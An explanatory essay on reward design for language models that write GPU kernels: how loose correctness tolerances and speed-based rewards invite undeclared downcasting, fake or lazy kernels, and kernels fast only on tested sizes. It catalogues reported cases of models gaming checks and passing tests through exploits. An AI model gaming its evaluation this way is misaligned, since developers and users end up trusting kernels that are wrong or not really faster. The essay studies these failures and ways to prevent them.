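When developers reward a language model for fast kernels, the model learns from every kernel that passes the correctness check. If the check accepts half-precision arithmetic for an fp32 task, training treats the half-precision kernel as a success. A small payoff model with invented numbers illustrates how much this depends on the tolerance.

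### An illustrative payoff

Suppose a model's reward is the speedup if its kernel passes and 0 if it fails. Its honest fp32 kernels are 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, and 95% of them pass, so their average reward is 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. Its half-precision kernels are 1.6 times as fast, so their average reward is higher if more than 1.14 / 1.6 ≈ 71% of them pass.

The tolerance largely sets that pass rate. Outputs near 1 that are rounded to fp16 pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³ but not at 10⁻⁴. If 90% of the fp16 kernels pass at 10⁻³, their average reward is 1.44, and training pushes the model toward them. If almost none pass at 10⁻⁴, their average reward is about 0, and the model learns to stay in fp32. The model hasn't been told which precision the user wants in either case.

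The change from one result to the other is abrupt because a single bad output fails the whole kernel. A kernel with a million outputs and independent errors passes 90% of the time if each output has a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the tolerance, but only 37% of the time if that chance is 1 in a million. The break-even pass rate of 71% corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 3 million, so a slightly wider tolerance can make half precision the better choice.

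Developers have tried several formulas for turning speed into reward. For each one, the table gives the pass rate above which a dishonest kernel earns more than the honest one. The last column is for a fake kernel that does almost no work and appears 283 times as fast as the baseline, as one softmax kernel did.

| Reward for a kernel that passes | Half-precision kernel, 1.6× | Fake kernel, 283× |
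|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 71% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 + speedup | 75% | 0.5% |
| 1 + speedup, counting at most 3× | 80% | 52% |
| 1 + 0.375 × (log₂ of speedup)², with the speed term at most 1.5 | 83% | 39% |
| 1, 2 or 3 points for reaching speed milestones, and −1 for a failure | 95% | 95% |
| Speedup − 0.1 for each decimal digit of accuracy lost | 94% | 0.4% |

A 3× cap on the speedup does little to discourage half precision, whose 1.6× speedup is below the cap. It has much more effect on the fake kernel. Under the plain speedup reward, the model gains reward on average by submitting fakes if 1 in 250 passes. With the cap and the bonus of 1, about half of them have to pass.

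The milestone row applies when the honest kernel is fast enough to earn all 3 points, so the dishonest kernels can earn more on average only by passing more often. If the honest kernel earns 2 points and the half-precision kernel earns 3, the break-even rate falls back to 71%.

The last row adds a penalty that grows with the error. Fp16 keeps about four fewer decimal digits than fp32, so the penalty lowers the half-precision kernel's reward by 0.39. If the reward instead shrank in proportion to the share of the tolerance that a kernel used, fp16 would lose almost nothing at a tolerance of 10⁻², because its rounding error near 1 is only about 2% of the tolerance. The break-even rate would then be 73%.

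A penalty per digit lowers the reward when a kernel loses accuracy that some users don't need, and it requires an accurate reference. If the reference is itself in low precision, as in Shi's RMSNorm example, a kernel gets a lower reward for being closer to the right answer.

### What developers have rewarded

*Kevin* used the reward 0.3 + speedup, where 0.3 is a bonus for correctness. A bonus of 1 made the model concentrate on correct kernels and explore fewer fast ones, and the reward stopped improving when there was no bonus. On 100 tasks, most of them new, the trained model's mean speedup over PyTorch was 1.10×, compared with 0.53× for the model it started from. Those means count an unsolved task as 0. The trained model solved 82% of the tasks and the starting model solved 56%, so the kernels did get faster, with the mean speedup on solved tasks rising from about 0.95× to 1.34×.

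The shape of the reward affects how fast the kernels become. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a ByteDance model on 6,000 synthetic tasks with the milestone reward. A correct kernel earned 1 point, or 2 if it took at least 5% less time than default PyTorch, or 3 if it also beat compiled PyTorch by that margin. They trained a second version on the raw speedup over compiled PyTorch:

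| Reward | Correct kernels | Faster than compiled PyTorch | Mean speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |

The researchers explain that raw speedups vary so much between tasks that a few easy tasks with huge gains dominate training. The comparison measured only speed and whether each version passed, so it doesn't show which version used lower precision.

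Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited the effect of extreme speedups in *CUDA-L1*. They took the median speedup over up to 30 minutes of timing, subtracted the average reward, divided by the standard deviation and capped the result at 1.5. They chose 1.5 because they regard a 1.5× speedup as significant, but the cap is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With an average speedup of 1.2×, the cap is at 1.5× if the standard deviation is 0.2 and at 2.7× if it is 1.

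The trained system solved 249 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×. Some of the largest gains were real. In one task, which multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, the PyTorch version builds the full diagonal matrix first. The generated kernel multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry and ran 64 times as fast, with fewer roundings. Dai and colleagues object that Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, so the results give little evidence about performance on new ones.

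*MusaCoder* (2026), on training models to write kernels for the Chinese company Moore Threads' GPUs, describes a reward that treats anomalous speedups as failures. Unless a person reviews the rejected kernels, such a rule can reject real gains like that 64× speedup along with the fakes.

Some developers also reward partial success. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for any kernel that compiles and 1.0 for a correct one, and adds the logarithmic speed term from the payoff table, capped at a 4× speedup. The paper reports that changing the cap made little difference. *Kevin*'s developers tried rewarding compilation but dropped it because the model began to write kernels that compiled but were wrong.

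*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward within each answer. If the kernel is correct, the reward is the speedup, up to 2×, for the part where the model plans its approach, and 1 for the part that contains the code. If the kernel fails, both rewards are 0. In the invented example, half precision would give a higher average planning reward if its pass rate were above 71%, but a higher average code reward only above 95%. The model could therefore learn to plan a downcast, because the code reward doesn't penalize one that passes reliably.

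### Lazy optimization

A reward for correctness and speed can also teach a model to avoid harder optimizations. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward of 1 + speedup, with speedup capped at 3×. The share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stalled after about 100 training steps. The models often rewrote one step that took little compute, such as a sum, and left the rest to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In one case, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

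Under this reward, an agent can earn more from a trivial rewrite than from an ambitious one. Suppose a trivial rewrite runs at 1.0× and passes 95% of the time, so it earns 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 on average. An ambitious kernel that runs at 1.5× earns 2.5 when it passes, so it has to pass more than 76% of the time to do better.

To change this, Liu and colleagues added the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels to the reward. With a share of 86%, which one of their kernels had, the break-even pass rate in this example falls from 76% to 57%. They also removed attempts with a share below 30% from the training data. After reinforcement learning, 20.0% of an 8-billion-parameter model's kernels on KernelBench's level 2 tasks were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, up from 5.6%. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 26.7%.

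Most of these speedups disappear against a stronger baseline. Against compiled PyTorch, the shares fell to 1.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.0% for Claude.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab saw similar behavior when it trained a model to write kernels for AMD GPUs with a speedup cap of 3×. The share of correct kernels on level 2 rose from 13% after ordinary fine-tuning to 60% after reinforcement learning, but none of the kernels was much faster than PyTorch. According to the lab, the model learned which changes were safe. It fused steps that take little compute, such as activations and bias additions, and left the convolution or matrix multiplication to PyTorch.

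This caution helps accuracy. A fused chain of fp32 steps does the same task as the original, so its small speedup is real. A model pushed to rewrite the expensive step will end up working on matrix multiplications and convolutions, where lower precision saves the most time. Fixing lazy optimization could therefore lead to more downcasting, although none of these experiments measured that.

### Hacks that need a loose tolerance

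In most of the hacks that developers report from training, the model misleads the timer, reuses memory that already holds the right answer, or calls PyTorch's own operation, none of which depends on the tolerance. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including running PyTorch's version and then passing the result through a kernel that only copies it. A stricter tolerance would not catch that last hack, because the output is exactly right.

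Crude checks can even encourage such behavior. Woo and colleagues found that two earlier models fine-tuned to write kernels produced more kernels that did not do the work themselves than their base models did. One of the fine-tuned models, AutoTriton, could earn a reward only if its code contained a marker that declares a GPU kernel. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes wrote a kernel with the marker but never called it.

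Reinforcement learning can quickly make a rare hack common. *Kevin* and several of the other systems use GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If only one of 16 attempts earns anything, its adjusted reward is √15, or about 3.9, whatever its speed. If half of the attempts succeed and earn the same amount, each gets 1. A hack that is the only success on a hard task therefore gets almost four times the reinforcement of an ordinary success on a task that half the attempts solve. *Kevin*'s developers saw this with smaller models, which could rarely write a correct kernel, and switched to a stronger one.

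A loose tolerance can provide that single success. Li and colleagues describe kernels that stored the answer for one input and returned it for a later input at the same memory address. That answer should be wrong for the later input, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass. This can happen on the kinds of task that METR filtered out of KernelBench. Li and colleagues checked kernels on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but the extra inputs don't help if each comparison is equally lenient. Dai and colleagues removed the opportunity by dropping training tasks whose outputs were almost the same for different inputs.

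Li and colleagues told the model in the prompt that its kernel must match the reference's function "exactly" or score 0, but the prompt did not mention a number format. A model that follows the prompt strictly would keep fp32, even though an fp16 kernel that was faster and passed the correctness check would earn a higher reward.

A milder case appears in *Kevin*'s showcase of a successful kernel. The task applies a convolution, tanh, a clamp and then GELU. PyTorch's default GELU uses the error function, but the kernel uses the common tanh approximation. After the earlier tanh, the values lie between −1 and 1, where the two versions of GELU differ by at most about 0.00015. This difference is about 2,500 times the fp32 unit roundoff but well within a tolerance of 10⁻². At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the kernel would fail for values close to −1, where the correct output is about −0.16 and the allowed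 error is about 0.00012.

The model may simply have used the more familiar formula, and many users would accept it. PyTorch offers the approximation as an option, but the task did not select it, so the tolerance allowed a substitution that the user had not chosen.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model twice and changed only the tolerance. The claim that a looser tolerance teaches a model to downcast therefore rests on the payoff argument and individual cases.

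Descriptions of these training systems give little detail about the tolerance. Both Dai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use KernelBench's check, so their tolerance depends on the KernelBench version. Woo and colleagues define correctness as equality with the reference on five random inputs. Few correct kernels could match the reference exactly, so their software presumably allows some difference.

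The nearest experiments don't vary the tolerance during training. *KernelBench-Verified* scored finished kernels at two tolerances, so the models had no chance to adapt. Liu and colleagues trained one version without their check for kernels that never run, and its progress stopped after about 50 steps. This shows that the check affects what a model learns, but the check doesn't measure accuracy.

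A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same fp32 tasks, each copy with a different tolerance (10⁻², 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴). The researchers would count the downcasts in each copy's kernels at regular intervals and score all the kernels with one strict check. They would also have to control for the fact that a stricter tolerance rejects more early attempts. This leaves the model fewer successes to learn from, so it may write worse kernels for reasons unrelated to precision.

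### Exploits without training

These problems can occur without training. A system that asks an existing model for many kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes also selects for whatever the check misses. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the researchers rejected 589 submissions, and 259 of them (44%) were undeclared downcasts.

In an early public case, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in February 2025 that used existing language models to search for fast kernels. Dai and colleagues cite a reader who timed a kernel with a claimed 150× speedup and found it three times slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Its researchers later released robust-kbench, a benchmark with stricter checks and more varied test conditions. *Kevin* describes a similar flaw in KernelBench,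 where a new kernel could receive memory that still held the reference's answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often search produces kernels that are fast only on the configurations used to score them. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for Apple GPUs. In each round, a model saw the best kernel so far and its scores and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After the search, Gallego ran the winning kernel on a configuration not used in scoring, such as a new problem size. The specifications explicitly required kernels to work for general parameters.

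Of 53 kernels that beat the starting kernel by at least 5% on the tested configurations, 16, or 30%, failed to do so on the new one. These are some of the failures:

| Task | Model | Speedup when tested | Speedup on the new configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast code only for size 32 |
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | Fast code only for the tested degree |
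| Multiplication of 128-bit polynomials | Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× | A rewritten subroutine that runs badly in the untested mode |
| Another cryptographic proof step | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answer | A wrong constant in code that the tests never ran |

The tolerance cannot explain most of these failures. Among the floating-point tasks, which allowed a tolerance, 7 of the 21 winning kernels failed. Among the integer tasks, which required bit-identical output, 9 of 32 failed, nearly the same rate. Only two of the 16 failures were wrong answers. The other 14 kernels were correct but no longer at least 5% faster, and Gallego judged two of those failures harmless because the new configuration left no room for improvement.

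A correct kernel that is slower outside the test still gives no speedup to a user who runs it there. Gallego's results also understate the problem in one way, because three specifications accidentally revealed the held-out configuration and four kernels passed by including special code for it. The special code disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the search.

Gallego also gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Each time the search keeps the better of two kernels, the choice reveals one bit about the test. After k comparisons on N test configurations, the measured score can exceed the true one by roughly √(k/N) times the range of possible scores. With ten comparisons and three configurations, that is about 1.8 times the range, so in the worst case a good score is no evidence that the kernel works on other configurations.

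Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a false speedup caused directly by the tolerance. An agent from Wafer, a startup that works on AI-written kernels, fused a matrix multiplication, a dropout step and a softmax into one kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU. The kernel appeared to be 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch, but its output was garbage. It had requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the hardware allows, so parts of its calculation read and wrote memory that wasn't allocated to it.

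The garbage passed because the tolerance was vacuous, as in KernelBench's softmax task. Correct outputs were about 0.00006, and the absolute tolerance was 0.001.

Wafer noticed the kernel only because it was implausibly fast. It finished in 0.020 ms, but the matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiplications and as many additions. Wafer estimates that this implies a speed roughly 1,000 times the chip's fp32 peak. AMD rates the chip at about 163 trillion fp32 operations per second, so 10 to 20 times the peak is closer, which is still impossible.

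Wafer responded by running each kernel several times and rejecting it if the outputs differed. This catches the memory bug, because the stray memory contains something different each time. It would not catch a kernel that always returns zeros, since the tolerance has not changed. Wafer calls the episode reward hacking, although the overflow looks like an ordinary mistake. A search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will keep it whether it passes because of a lucky bug or a deliberate exploit.

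A high pass rate is weak evidence that an agent's kernels are correct, because incorrect kernels can pass too. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a system from Meta that searches for kernels using existing models, passes all 250 KernelBench tasks, including a softmax task that a kernel returning zeros can also pass.

### Letting the agent change only the schedule

One way to avoid the problem is to prevent the agent from changing the arithmetic. In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel that helps train its Gemini models, but let it change only the rule that divides a large multiplication into tiles. The kernel became 23% faster. Because AlphaEvolve could not change the underlying operation, every candidate was correct by construction, and the reward could be the running time alone.

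Other results suggest that changing a kernel's schedule can make it much faster. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a layer normalization kernel that ran at 1.04 times PyTorch's speed. It then raised this to 1.21× and then 1.45× by changing the block size, the number of threads and the number of pipeline stages. One of *Kevin*'s kernels went from 1.19× to 1.93× when the model fixed the size of the convolution's filter at compile time, which let the compiler write out the loops in full.

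Two risks remain even when the agent controls only the schedule. Some schedules add a rounding, such as a split matrix multiplication that stores its partial sums in bf16, so the list of permitted schedules has to exclude them. A kernel can also be correct everywhere but fast only at the tested sizes. In Gallego's study, one Opus 4.7 kernel limited the size of its thread groups and gained 1.46× on the tested grids, but ran at 0.97× on the new grid.

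The restriction also rules out some of the best ideas. An agent that could only choose tile sizes would never find the 64× shortcut for the diagonal matrix or FlashAttention, whose speed comes from reorganizing the softmax.

### Stating the precision in the prompt

If the agent is free to rewrite the arithmetic, the task can include a precision plan. For a matrix multiplication, the plan could be as short as "read fp32, multiply and add in fp32, store fp32, no TF32". An agent that follows the plan doesn't have to guess whether the user would accept a downcast.

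Models use details in a specification. In Gallego's study, they wrote code for the held-out configuration when the text disclosed it, but not when the text omitted it. The same specifications required general code, but the models still tuned their kernels to the tested cases. Most of the fast attempts at one KernelQuest task also broke its precision rules, and o3 ignored the ban on copying in RE-Bench.

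A precision plan therefore needs a check that enforces it. If the tester derives the allowed error from the plan, as Shi's numoracle does, nearly every honest fp32 kernel passes and most half-precision kernels fail. In the payoff example, the agent then receives a reward close to 1.2 for the honest kernel and close to 0 for the half-precision kernel, so it gains nothing by ignoring the plan.

### Reporting error as a second objective

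A benchmark can also report the error next to the speedup and leave the choice to the user. Suppose that a search finds three kernels for the same task:

| Kernel | Speedup | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1.2× | 0.000001 |
| fp16 | 1.6× | 0.0005 |
| bf16 | 1.5× | 0.004 |

The bf16 kernel is slower and less accurate than the fp16 one, so nobody who has both kernels needs it. The choice between the other two depends on what the output is for, and a single score would hide that choice.

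Training needs a single number for each attempt, so a developer has to combine the speed and error measurements. One option is to state a different error limit in each task, such as 10⁻⁶ in one and 10⁻³ in another, and reward speed only within that limit. The model would then have a reason to use fp16 when the task allows it and fp32 when it does not. If every task had the same limit, the model could get as much reward by always using the same precision.

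The error measurement has to be harder to fool than the pass-or-fail check it replaces. The hinge-loss kernel that mixed up rows and columns would have shown a tiny error. The tester should measure the error against an fp64 reference, on inputs that the agent has not seen and that vary enough to expose such a mistake.
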